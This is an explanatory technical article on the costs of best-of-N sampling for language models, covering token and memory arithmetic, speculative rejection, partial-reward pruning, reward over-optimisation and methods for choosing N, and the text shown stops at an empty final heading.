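# Best-of-N sampling in practice: compute cost, speculative rejection and software

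## What does best-of-N sampling cost as N grows?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system generates N separate responses to one prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite uses of it from 2020 and 2021 and describe it as still a strong baseline. Generating N responses takes roughly N times as many tokens as generating one, but the wait is less than N times as long. Scoring the responses takes additional compute.

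### How the method works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Generation stops when the software picks a special end token. Because the choices are random, the same prompt leads to different responses on different runs, and best-of-N depends on that variety.

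A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses that people have compared; other reward models estimate whether mathematics or code is correct. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that training on comparisons captures only relative preferences within a prompt, so scores of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another don't show which response is better. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

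With N responses, or candidates, drawn independently from the model, the method returns

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} r(x, y),$$

where "arg max" means the candidate at which the score is largest. Suppose that N is 4, that the prompt asks for an explanation of tides for a ten-year-old, and that the four candidates score 1.3, −0.4, 2.1 and 0.9. The user gets the third one. The system throws the other three away, having spent about as much on each of them as on the winner.

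### Tokens and scoring

The number of generated tokens grows in proportion to N. If responses average 2,000 tokens, best-of-16 generates 32,000 tokens to return one 2,000-token response. On a hosted service, the customer pays for all the generated tokens. For example, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a parameter, n, for requesting several responses at once, and the customer is charged for the tokens in every response. Newer OpenAI models reject this parameter, so a client has to send separate requests.

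Scoring adds N runs of the reward model. Each run is much quicker than writing the response, because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*), so a reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations to score 128 candidates of 2,000 tokens each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, would take around four seconds to do this at its peak rate, compared with about 0.03 seconds for one candidate. The reward model's weights also take up 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, cite both the added memory and the added delay as drawbacks of using a reward model for best-of-N.

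### How many candidates fit in memory

To produce a new token, a model's attention layers look back at every earlier token through two sets of numbers, the keys and the values. Serving software stores these numbers so that the model need not recompute them at each step. The store is the KV cache, and it grows by a fixed amount with every token of every candidate:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

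The 2 stands for keys and values. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model that appears repeatedly in work on best-of-N, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and a model dimension of 4,096 split over 32 attention heads, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The head dimension is therefore 128. At two bytes per number, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the same figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

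A candidate of 2,000 tokens therefore occupies 262 MB by the time it finishes. The model's weights take about 16 GB, so a GPU with 80 GB has 64 GB left, enough for 244 candidates. If an 8-billion-parameter reward model is loaded on the same GPU, only 183 fit. Both numbers are upper limits, since the software also needs working memory and other users' requests may take up space.

The number of candidates that fit in memory depends heavily on the model's design. Llama-2-13B, an older model, has 40 key-value heads per layer, compared with 8 in Llama-3-8B, and Singh puts its cache at 0.82 MB per token. With its 26 GB of weights loaded, an 80 GB card has room for only 32 candidates of 2,000 tokens. According to Singh, older software that reserved space in advance wasted 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory on production workloads, which would cut the 244 candidates to about 50 to 100. Current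 serving engines allocate memory in small blocks as responses grow and waste less than 4 percent.

The compute and memory used for the prompt need not grow with N. All candidates start from the same prompt, so the model can process it once and reuse the result for each candidate. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the serving engine vLLM, describes how parallel samples share one stored copy of the prompt's cache. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports prompt sharing across requests in both vLLM and another engine, SGLang. For a 500-token prompt, one copy of the cache takes 66 MB, while 244 copies would take 16 GB.

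Most of the cache memory is unused early in generation because every candidate is still short. Methods that drop weak candidates early use this spare memory.

### Why waiting time grows more slowly, and when it stops doing so

Latency is the time a user waits between sending the prompt and receiving the answer. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes the latency of best-of-N as largely unaffected by N, because the candidates can run in parallel. To produce a token, a GPU must fetch nearly all of the model's weights from memory, about 15 GB for Llama-3-8B, but it does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Singh calculates that an H100 generating a single response can use only about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity. When several candidates run in one batch, the GPU fetches the weights once per step for all of them and does the extra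 arithmetic with capacity that would otherwise be idle.

The KV cache does not share this advantage. Each candidate has its own, and the GPU must reread all of it at every step, so, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, memory speed limits this part of the work at any batch size. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) gives a formula for the bytes that one step of Llama-3.1-8B reads:

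bytes per step ≈ 1.50 × 10¹⁰ + 1.31 × 10⁵ × B × L

B is the number of sequences in the batch and L is their length in tokens. The first term is the weights and the second is the cache. Dividing their sum by the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second gives the time per step. At a length of 2,000 tokens, a step takes 4.6 milliseconds for one candidate, 5.7 for 16 and 14.5 for 128. The cache becomes larger than the weights at about 57 candidates of that length.

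Summed over a whole 2,000-token response, the formula gives 9.0 seconds for one candidate, 10.2 for 16 and 19.0 for 128. These are best cases, because they assume the hardware runs at its rated speed and exclude the time spent on the prompt and on scoring. It is fair to call waiting time "largely unaffected by N" at 16 candidates but not at 128, although even 128 take only about twice as long as one. Wang and colleagues, who timed Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, also found that parallel candidates take longer than a single response.

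Slower steps are one of three reasons that Jacobson and colleagues give for latency rising with N, and queueing is another. When the server lacks room for all N candidates, some must wait for others to finish, and the total time moves towards the sum of the candidates' times. A thousand candidates of 2,000 tokens need 262 GB of cache, so they would have to run in at least five rounds on one 80 GB card or be spread across five cards. On a busy server, queueing starts at a much smaller N because other people's requests hold part of the memory.

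The last reason is that a batch finishes only when its longest candidate does, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a very long one. The delay is worse for users than the average time suggests. A chat program normally shows a response word by word as the model writes it, but under best-of-N the user sees nothing until the last candidate has finished and the reward model has scored it, since any candidate might still score highest.

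How these effects add up depends on the server. Jacobson and colleagues simulated cases in which the share of latency that grows in proportion to N ranges from none to all, and they expect a typical server to lie somewhere in between. They did not measure this share on a live system.

### What the extra candidates buy

The gain from best-of-N sampling can be measured by the chosen response's percentile, which is the share of the language model's possible responses to that prompt that the reward model would rank below it. If the reward model never gives two candidates the same score, the best of N candidates has an expected percentile of N/(N+1).

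The argument, which Beirami and colleagues give in terms of win rates, takes a few lines. Draw N+1 responses, give N of them to best-of-N and keep the last one as an ordinary response. Each of the N+1 is equally likely to be the highest-scoring, so the ordinary response comes out on top with probability 1/(N+1), and the best of the N beats it with probability N/(N+1). Subtracting the value for N−1 candidates shows what the Nth one adds:

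N/(N+1) − (N−1)/N = 1/(N(N+1))

The table compares this gain with the costs for Llama-3-8B on an H100 when every candidate is 2,000 tokens long. The generation times are the best cases from the formula above.

| N | Tokens generated | KV cache at the end | Generation time | Expected percentile | Points added by the Nth candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.26 GB | 9.0 s | 50.0 | 50 |
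| 4 | 8,000 | 1.0 GB | 9.3 s | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 32,000 | 4.2 GB | 10.2 s | 94.1 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 128,000 | 16.8 GB | 14.0 s | 98.5 | 0.024 |
| 128 | 256,000 | 33.6 GB | 19.0 s | 99.2 | 0.006 |

Going from one candidate to four raises the best candidate's expected percentile by 30 points. Going from 64 to 128 doubles the number of tokens generated and adds less than one point. The expected distance from the top of the distribution is 1/(N+1), so halving it takes roughly twice as many candidates. By the same arithmetic, the longest of 16 candidates is on average at about the 94th percentile of the model's response lengths, so waiting for it can take a long time.

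Tied scores reduce the gain from best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Counting ties as half a win, best-of-N beats an ordinary response at most 75 percent of the time, however large N becomes, because the ordinary response is also the better output half the time. The gain is also limited for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer on every run and extra candidates are mostly duplicates.

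A more serious limit is that the percentile measures the reward model's ranking, which can be wrong. A careful human reader might place a candidate at the 99th percentile much lower. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the learned reward, which selects the response, from the true reward, which defines its quality. At large N the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, a failure known as reward over-optimisation. The table's percentile column is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the benefit.

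### Paying at every request or paying once

The main alternative to best-of-N is fine-tuning, which trains the model further so that a single response is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, adjusts the model's weights so that its responses score higher on a reward model. The developer does this training once, and afterwards the model generates only one response per request. Best-of-N needs no training run, and an operator can change N or replace the reward model between requests, but the model has to generate N responses for every prompt.

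Sun and colleagues regard best-of-N as highly competitive with fine-tuning in quality. They put practical values of N between 4 and 128, but say that matching the best fine-tuning methods may take 1,000 to 60,000. At 244 candidates per GPU, generating 60,000 candidates would occupy 246 GPUs for a single prompt.

Developers can also combine the two by running best-of-N on a set of training prompts and fine-tuning the model on the winning responses. Sun and colleagues note that this procedure played a key role in the alignment of Llama 2 and Llama 3. It turns a running cost into a fixed one. With 10,000 training prompts and N = 16, the developer generates 160,000 responses once. Each later request then needs one response instead of 16, so the responses saved equal those generated for training after about 10,700 requests. This calculation leaves out the cost of scoring and the training run.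 It also assumes that one response from the fine-tuned model is as good as the best of 16 from the original, which a developer would have to test. If that holds, running best-of-N at every request makes economic sense mainly for low traffic, for reward models that change often, or for prompts where a better answer is worth many times the price of an ordinary one.

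## How does speculative rejection cut the cost, and how much does it save?

Speculative rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, starts far more candidates than the GPU has memory to finish, using cache memory that would otherwise sit unused early in generation. Each time memory runs short, it drops the weakest candidates. In their tests, speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. That ratio depends a good deal on the software they compared against, and the gain was smaller for the one instruction-tuned model they tried.

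### The algorithm

The method replaces N with a rejection rate, alpha, which is the fraction of candidates to drop in each round. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting batch from the GPU's free memory and the length of the prompt. Sun and colleagues give 5,000 candidates as an example.
2. Generate all the candidates in parallel until memory is almost full.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model, finished or not. The score of an unfinished candidate is its partial reward.
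4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction alpha. Set aside any finished candidates that survive.
5. Let the unfinished survivors grow into the freed memory, and return to step 3 when it fills again.
6. When no unfinished candidates remain, return the finished one with the highest score.

With alpha at zero and a starting batch of N, this is ordinary best-of-N.

Speculative rejection, which discards whole candidate responses, is easily confused with speculative decoding, which accepts or rejects individual tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. This speeds up generation of a single response and needs no reward model. Sun and colleagues note that a system could use both methods at once.

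### A worked example

Suppose a GPU has room for 120,000 cached tokens, the batch starts with 1,000 candidates, alpha is 0.5, and every response would run to 960 tokens. Memory fills when the candidates reach 120 tokens each. The system drops 500, and the other 500 can grow to 240 tokens each before memory fills again.

| Length reached | Candidates still running | Tokens added | Total generated |
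|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 240 | 500 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| 480 | 250 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| 960 | 125 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

Finishing all 1,000 would have taken 960,000 tokens, so the method generates 31 percent as many. In general, each round frees a fraction α of the memory, and the survivors refill it. If the memory holds M tokens, the method therefore generates about M(1 + αk) tokens over k rounds of rejection.

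The hardware saving is larger than the token saving. Ordinary best-of-N could finish only 125 candidates in this memory, so best-of-1000 would need eight such GPUs. Speculative rejection needs only one, on which it generates 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-125 would. By the timing formula for Llama-3-8B on an H100, generation would take at least 7.5 seconds with speculative rejection, compared with 6.6 for best-of-125.

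Scoring also takes compute. If the reward model rereads each candidate from the start, it processes 120,000 tokens every time memory fills, or 480,000 in this example. With alpha at 0.1, getting from 1,000 candidates to 125 takes about 20 rounds, and the reward model processes about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 960,000 for best-of-1000. Sun and colleagues found that a small alpha gives higher final rewards but takes slightly longer, partly because of this scoring.

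### What the tests found

The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help stealing from a bank account. A response that began by refusing scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to describe hackers' methods scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

They also generated 1,000 responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each at token 256 and at the end. The response with the highest final score had a partial reward of 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every response below 2.92 at that point would have kept the winner and saved about 85.5 percent of the tokens. This is an ideal case, since in practice no one knows the winner's partial reward in advance. The percentage may also count only the tokens after the cut, because stopping at token 256 can save 85.5 percent of all tokens only if responses average roughly 1,770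 tokens or more, which is long for a chat answer.

The main experiment ran 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions for testing chat models, on H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The largest batch best-of-N could complete on one GPU was 120 candidates. Sun and colleagues then doubled N repeatedly up to 3,840, counting one more GPU for every 120 candidates, and compared the rewards with those of speculative rejection on a single GPU. With Llama-3-8B and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, speculative rejection matched the rewards of best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs, or an N of about 1,920 to 3,840.

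This result compares the hardware needed for equal reward at a similar latency. Not every user of best-of-N can cut costs by a factor of 16, because an operator content with best-of-16 already needs only one GPU and has much less to gain. Sun and colleagues also say that the ratio varies between pairs of language model and reward model, and the 16-to-32 range comes from one pair.

A higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer, so GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, also compared responses with those of best-of-120. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, where 50 would mean no improvement.

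| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Best-of-1920 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative rejection, alpha 0.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

For Mistral-7B, best-of-3840 did better than speculative rejection, which landed between best-of-960 and best-of-1920, the equivalent of 8 to 16 GPUs. For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection's win rate was 14 points higher than best-of-N's, which is strange because best-of-N had stopped improving by about N = 480 and speculative rejection is designed to imitate it with less compute. Perhaps repeated scoring favours responses that are good from the first sentence, and the judge also rates those highly, but the experiment isn't enough to tell. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of the experiments. With 100 prompts, the standard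 error of a win rate can be as large as 5 points, so chance could account for much of the Mistral-7B gap but less easily for the Llama-3-8B one.

The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model of the three and so the closest to what a chat service would run. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its shorter responses, which leave fewer chances to reject any. A second experiment, which replaced the reward model with the language model's own average log-probability for the response, shows the same pattern. Speculative rejection used 30.6 times less GPU time than best-of-3840 for Llama-3-8B, but 12.1 times less for the Instruct version.

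### A weak baseline

For best-of-N, Sun and colleagues used the standard generate() function in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. For speculative rejection, they wrote their own inference system, which calculates how many tokens will fit in memory and reserves the space beforehand. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of better code. In the log-probability experiment, the saving for Mistral-7B was 76.9 times, which they attribute partly to an inefficient attention implementation in Transformers. By their figures, speculative rejection took less than half as long as best-of-120 on the same GPU, although it started with more candidates.

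Memory handling matters even more. The generate() function keeps a batch together until its longest response ends, so every candidate takes up as much cache as the longest one. A serving engine with paged memory, such as vLLM, allocates space as each response grows and reuses it when a candidate finishes. If responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 500 tokens, all 3,840 would need about 252 GB of cache, which fits on four 80 GB cards instead of 32. Much of the baseline's hardware may therefore be needed only because of how generate() handles memory. Speculative rejection would also run better on a paged engine, so the ratio between the two methods could move either way.

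No published study appears to compare speculative rejection with best-of-N on a serving engine with paged memory, so for now the 16-to-32 figure is best read as a result against generate().

The responses were also short by the standards of current reasoning models. 120 candidates from Llama-3-8B could fit on one card only if none exceeded about 4,100 tokens. Reasoning models average roughly 7,000 to 14,000 tokens per attempt on competition mathematics and hard science questions, judging by the totals in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Rejecting candidates early can save more computation when responses are longer, but the decision is then based on a smaller share of each response.

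### When partial rewards mislead

Developers normally train reward models on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained this way may assign arbitrary scores to incomplete ones. The training objective pushes the preferred response's score above the other's and contains no term for incomplete responses. The positive correlations that Sun and colleagues measured show that real reward models do carry over to unfinished text to some extent, but the training does not guarantee this.

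Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how large the problem is for very short beginnings. They took pairs of chatbot responses in which people preferred one, cut both at the same token and checked which beginning the reward model scored higher. It gave the higher score to the beginning of the preferred response 57 percent of the time at 5 tokens and 60 percent at 50 tokens, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reward models agreed more than 65 percent of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models standing in for human judges, about which beginning was better. The low accuracy above is therefore partly due to a good beginning being limited evidence of a good ending.

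These lengths matter because a very large starting batch forces an early first cut. With 5,000 candidates of Llama-3-8B on an 80 GB card, memory fills when each candidate reaches about 98 tokens, or 73 if the reward model shares the card. The 85.5 percent example used scores from token 256, when the reward model had much more text to evaluate.

Poor partial rewards do more harm if they are misleading than if they are merely uninformative. If they were pure noise, the 125 survivors in the worked example would be a random sample of the 1,000, and the result would be as good as ordinary best-of-125. The GPU could have run best-of-125 anyway, so the operator would have wasted compute but lost no quality. The serious risk is a task where the best responses tend to start badly, because the method would then systematically remove them.

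Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that, with the same total budget, sampling more alternatives for the early parts of a response worked better than spreading the samples evenly, and concentrating them at the end worked worst. They tested harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics, and in the first two the tone is usually clear within a sentence or so. They suggest that late text may matter most in other cases, such as a plot twist in a story or the final return statement of a program.

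### Reward models for unfinished text

One option is to train the reward model to score unfinished responses. Sun and colleagues suggest a model that predicts the expected final score from any point in a response, but leave it to future work. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains a model to give an unfinished response the score of its best possible completion. That target suits a search that can look for the best completion. Speculative rejection samples only one continuation per candidate, so a beginning with one excellent but very unlikely ending would score too high.

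Xie and colleagues cut preference pairs at random points and train on the beginnings, assuming that the better response also has the better beginning. They discard pairs where an existing reward model's scores contradict this assumption and give more weight to pairs where its confidence is high. For ordinary best-of-64 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this training raised the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unmodified model's from 71.7 to 77.7 percent. For best-of-16, the share fell from 69 to 67 percent.

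A process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, already works with unfinished text. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied such models to beam search, which builds solutions one step at a time and extends the most promising ones in several ways. Their version scores each new step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the best quarter. They report 1.4 to 9 times fewer arithmetic operations on mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy.

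Their detailed results vary more across models and cutoffs. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B with 64 beams fell from 51.4 to 47.2 percent with a cut at 32 tokens. A cut at 64 tokens kept accuracy at 51.2 percent but saved only 9 percent of the operations. With a cut at 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 58.8 to 66.1 percent, and it used 2.7 times fewer operations.

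The scores at 64 tokens correlated above 0.9 with the scores for the same step once complete. Predicting a step's final score from its first half is much easier than predicting a whole answer's score from its opening, so this result only weakly supports speculative rejection. Cheshmi and colleagues also warn that early rejection may discard the eventual best candidate in creative writing or in programming that involves backtracking.

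### Cutting once, near the start

An early mistake often ruins a reasoning model's long solution. Liao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 40 percent when the first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer. Their method generates the first 512 tokens of each of 64 candidates, scores these openings with a process reward model and completes the best 16. Generating 16 full solutions and 48 abandoned openings took 216,000 tokens, or 28 percent of the 766,000 needed for 64 full solutions.

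Across four models, average accuracy stayed within about one point of the result with all 64 candidates, and the largest change was an improvement from 67.8 to 68.9 percent. A shorter opening of 256 tokens did worse. These experiments ran on vLLM, which is a stronger baseline than generate(). However, the final answer came from a majority vote among the candidates instead of the highest reward, so losing the single best solution can do less harm than it would in best-of-N.

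A vote over 16 ordinary solutions would use even less compute, at 25 percent, so pruning is only worthwhile if it keeps better candidates than a random choice would. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. They kept 8 of 64 candidates after 2,048 tokens and compared the average accuracy of the 8 with that of all 64, which is what random pruning would give. For the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, selection by a separate trained judge beat random pruning on one mathematics competition and did worse on three. On HMMT 2025, one of those three, accuracy was 45.4 percent with the judge and 48.1 percent with random pruning.

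The paper's own method, STOP, did better. It appends a few special tokens to each unfinished solution, and a small trained add-on uses the existing KV cache to estimate the chance of success. On HMMT 2025, STOP raised the average to 52.9 percent while using 76 percent fewer tokens than completing all 64 solutions. Checking took 0.20 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.13 seconds for the separate judge, which must process all the text again. STOP requires an initial training run with up to 32 sampled continuations per training example, and access to the model's internals, which hosted services don't normally provide.

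*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses a similar signal and, like speculative rejection, prunes candidates when the KV cache fills the GPU's memory. It scores candidates from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that each layer computes. With 32 candidates per problem, accuracy on HMMT 2025 stayed between 68.3 and 73.3 percent as the memory allowance rose from 50 to 90 percent of a 96 GB card. Smaller allowances meant earlier pruning, which did little harm on this test, though the best score came with the most memory.

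### Choosing by agreement

Wang and colleagues' ST-BoN also uses hidden states, but has no reward model or other trained scorer. It extends N candidates until no two are identical, then continues for another 20 tokens. At each of these tokens, it summarises how every candidate's hidden states change from layer to layer and picks the candidate whose summary is closest to the others. It then completes the candidate picked most often and drops the rest. In one illustrated case, it made its final choice at token 38 of a 359-token answer.

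Wang and colleagues report over 90 percent less peak cache memory for ten or more candidates and about half the latency. The memory figure excludes the model's weights. For 16 candidates of 2,000 tokens on Llama-3-8B, saving 90 percent of the 4.2 GB cache would reduce total memory use by about 19 percent. The latency figure again comes from a comparison with generate(). According to the timing formula, dropping 15 of 16 such candidates could reduce latency by at most 12 percent at the hardware's best speed. The rest of the measured saving must come from software that runs below that speed or from no longer waiting for the longest candidate.

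With ten or more candidates, ST-BoN matched or beat the accuracy of full best-of-N on three of four reasoning datasets. It was slightly less accurate on the fourth, MATH, where the competing reward model had specialised training. Agreement between candidates is a reasonable guide when several lines of reasoning lead to one correct answer. But the candidate closest to the others is typical, so ST-BoN is poorly suited to finding a rare response much better than the rest, which is the main reason to use a large N.

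## How should N be chosen?

In practice, N ranges from 4, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, to about 128, though some research uses 1,000 to 60,000. Budget limits N, and so does reward over-optimisation: beyond some N, the winning candidate is increasingly likely to be one the reward model has overrated. An operator can find a good fixed N by testing different values on sample prompts. Adaptive best-of-N, which sets the number of candidates for each prompt while running, could in theory halve the number generated, but it saves much less when users are waiting for the answer.

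### What the budget allows

Suppose an operator values an answer by its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one candidate costs c on the same scale. Another candidate is worth drawing if its expected gain is at least c. The Nth candidate adds 1/(N(N+1)) on average, so the best fixed N is the largest one for which N(N+1) is at most 1/c. If c is 0.0005, a twentieth of a percentile point, then 1/c is 2,000 and the best N is 44. If each candidate cost a quarter as much, the best N would only double, to 88.

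This assumes that whoever chooses N also pays for it. A provider that runs best-of-N for customers and charges for every generated token earns more from a larger N, so it has an incentive to draw more candidates than the improvement justifies. Customers can avoid the problem by setting N themselves or by paying a fixed price per returned answer.

### Why a larger N can give worse answers

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong on a few rare ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good response. Best-of-16 would return a bad response 1.6 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return one 63 percent of the time. Quality can therefore rise with N and then fall, a pattern for which later work usually cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

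Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a chosen standard of quality. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the language model rarely produces responses that meet the standard, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the language model's responses. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. The N that minimises the sum is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error to one eighth makes the best N four times as large. Nobody knows C and ε for a particular prompt, so the formula can't be used to calculate N.

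The same paper tested best-of-8,192 with four reward models, using subsamples of 20,000 responses per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 3.3 |
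| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 21.7 |

The N at which over-optimisation begins depends on the reward model. On GSM8K, sampling 8,192 candidates gave worse results than sampling one when the weakest reward model chose among them, but still gave a clear improvement with the two largest reward models.

Huang and colleagues also propose a selection method that accepts a response with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a cutoff. On GSM8K, this method turned the loss with OASST into a gain of 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, it did about as well as best-of-N or slightly worse, even after tuning.

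### A contest between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the decline for problems whose answers can be checked. Best-of-N succeeds when a correct answer has the highest score. With few candidates, this depends mostly on the average scores of correct and wrong answers, but with many it depends on the rare, very high scores in each group (the upper tails).

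If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). Wrong answers that score lower on average but vary more will therefore catch up eventually, at about

$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}} - \sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose that right answers score one point higher on average than wrong answers, and that the standard deviation of scores is 1.0 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. N* is then about 259. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4 instead, N* falls to about 23.

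Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination leads to over-optimisation.

They use this as a warning sign of oversampling, which they call tail tension. As candidates arrive, the software fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores and treats the group with the higher average as the correct answers. Sampling stops if the lower-scoring group has the wider spread and the number of candidates has reached the estimated N*. In tests with RAMO, a reward model especially prone to over-optimisation, the rule improved accuracy and reduced computation on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have declined, but it did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping.

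The rule never stops before 32 candidates, so it can't help an operator who runs best-of-16. It also has to estimate two spreads from a few dozen unlabelled scores. A small error in one spread can change N* a lot, as in the example above. The rule is better suited to flagging prompts for a closer look than to setting N precisely.

### Testing a fixed N

A more direct approach is to measure quality at each N on a sample of typical prompts. The operator draws one large pool of responses per prompt, scores them with the reward model and separately measures how good each one is. The same pool then serves for every N. If it contains M responses, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the kth response wins in this share of all possible groups of N:

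$$\binom{k-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

Multiplying each response's quality by its share and adding up gives the expected quality of best-of-N.

A pool of five answers, ordered from lowest score to highest, might be wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. A single draw is then right 40 percent of the time, best-of-2 50 percent, best-of-3 40 percent, best-of-4 20 percent and best-of-5 never. The best choice is N = 2, although the winner's average score keeps rising up to N = 5.

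The pool of M responses per prompt should be much larger than the largest N under test, since at N = M each prompt has only one possible group. Generating the pool takes considerable compute, but only once. For 500 prompts with 512 responses each, it means generating 256,000 responses, as many as best-of-16 uses for 16,000 requests.

The quality measure must be independent of the reward model that selects the response. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show why with 1,319 GSM8K problems and three language models. With OASST as the reward model, the selected response's score rose with N for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Known answers or software tests work well where they exist. For open-ended writing, the operator needs human ratings or at least a different model as judge.

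Rating hundreds of responses per prompt by hand is usually too expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one real rating per prompt, such as a user's reaction to the response the system showed. A second model predicts the quality of the other responses, and the real ratings are used to correct its errors. The method weights each correction by how likely best-of-N is to return that response, relative to a single draw. For a response at percentile F in a pool without duplicates, this weight is N × F^(N−1).

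At N = 16, a response at the 95th percentile has a weight of 7.4, while one at the median has almost none. At N = 256, even a response at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate depends on the few prompts whose rated response was near the very top. In a synthetic test, the 95 percent confidence interval was about nine times wider at N = 256 than at N = 8.

### Two rules for picking the number

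Schweisthal and colleagues give two ways to choose N from these estimates. Value Maximization takes the N with the highest estimated quality. Safe Improvement calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single response and takes the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses N = 1.

Suppose N = 16 improves quality by an estimated 6 points, with a lower bound of 4, and N = 64 by an estimated 7 points, with a lower bound of 2. Value Maximization picks 64 and Safe Improvement picks 16. The bounds account for the operator comparing several values of N on the same data, which makes a lucky result more likely. With enough data, the probability that Safe Improvement does worse than a single response is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

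In the test with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, always using 256 candidates often did harm. Both rules did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than Value Maximization. But neither rule accounts for the compute used to generate candidates, so an operator who finds that 16 and 64 candidates perform almost equally well should normally use 16 with either rule.

### Stopping when the best score is high enough

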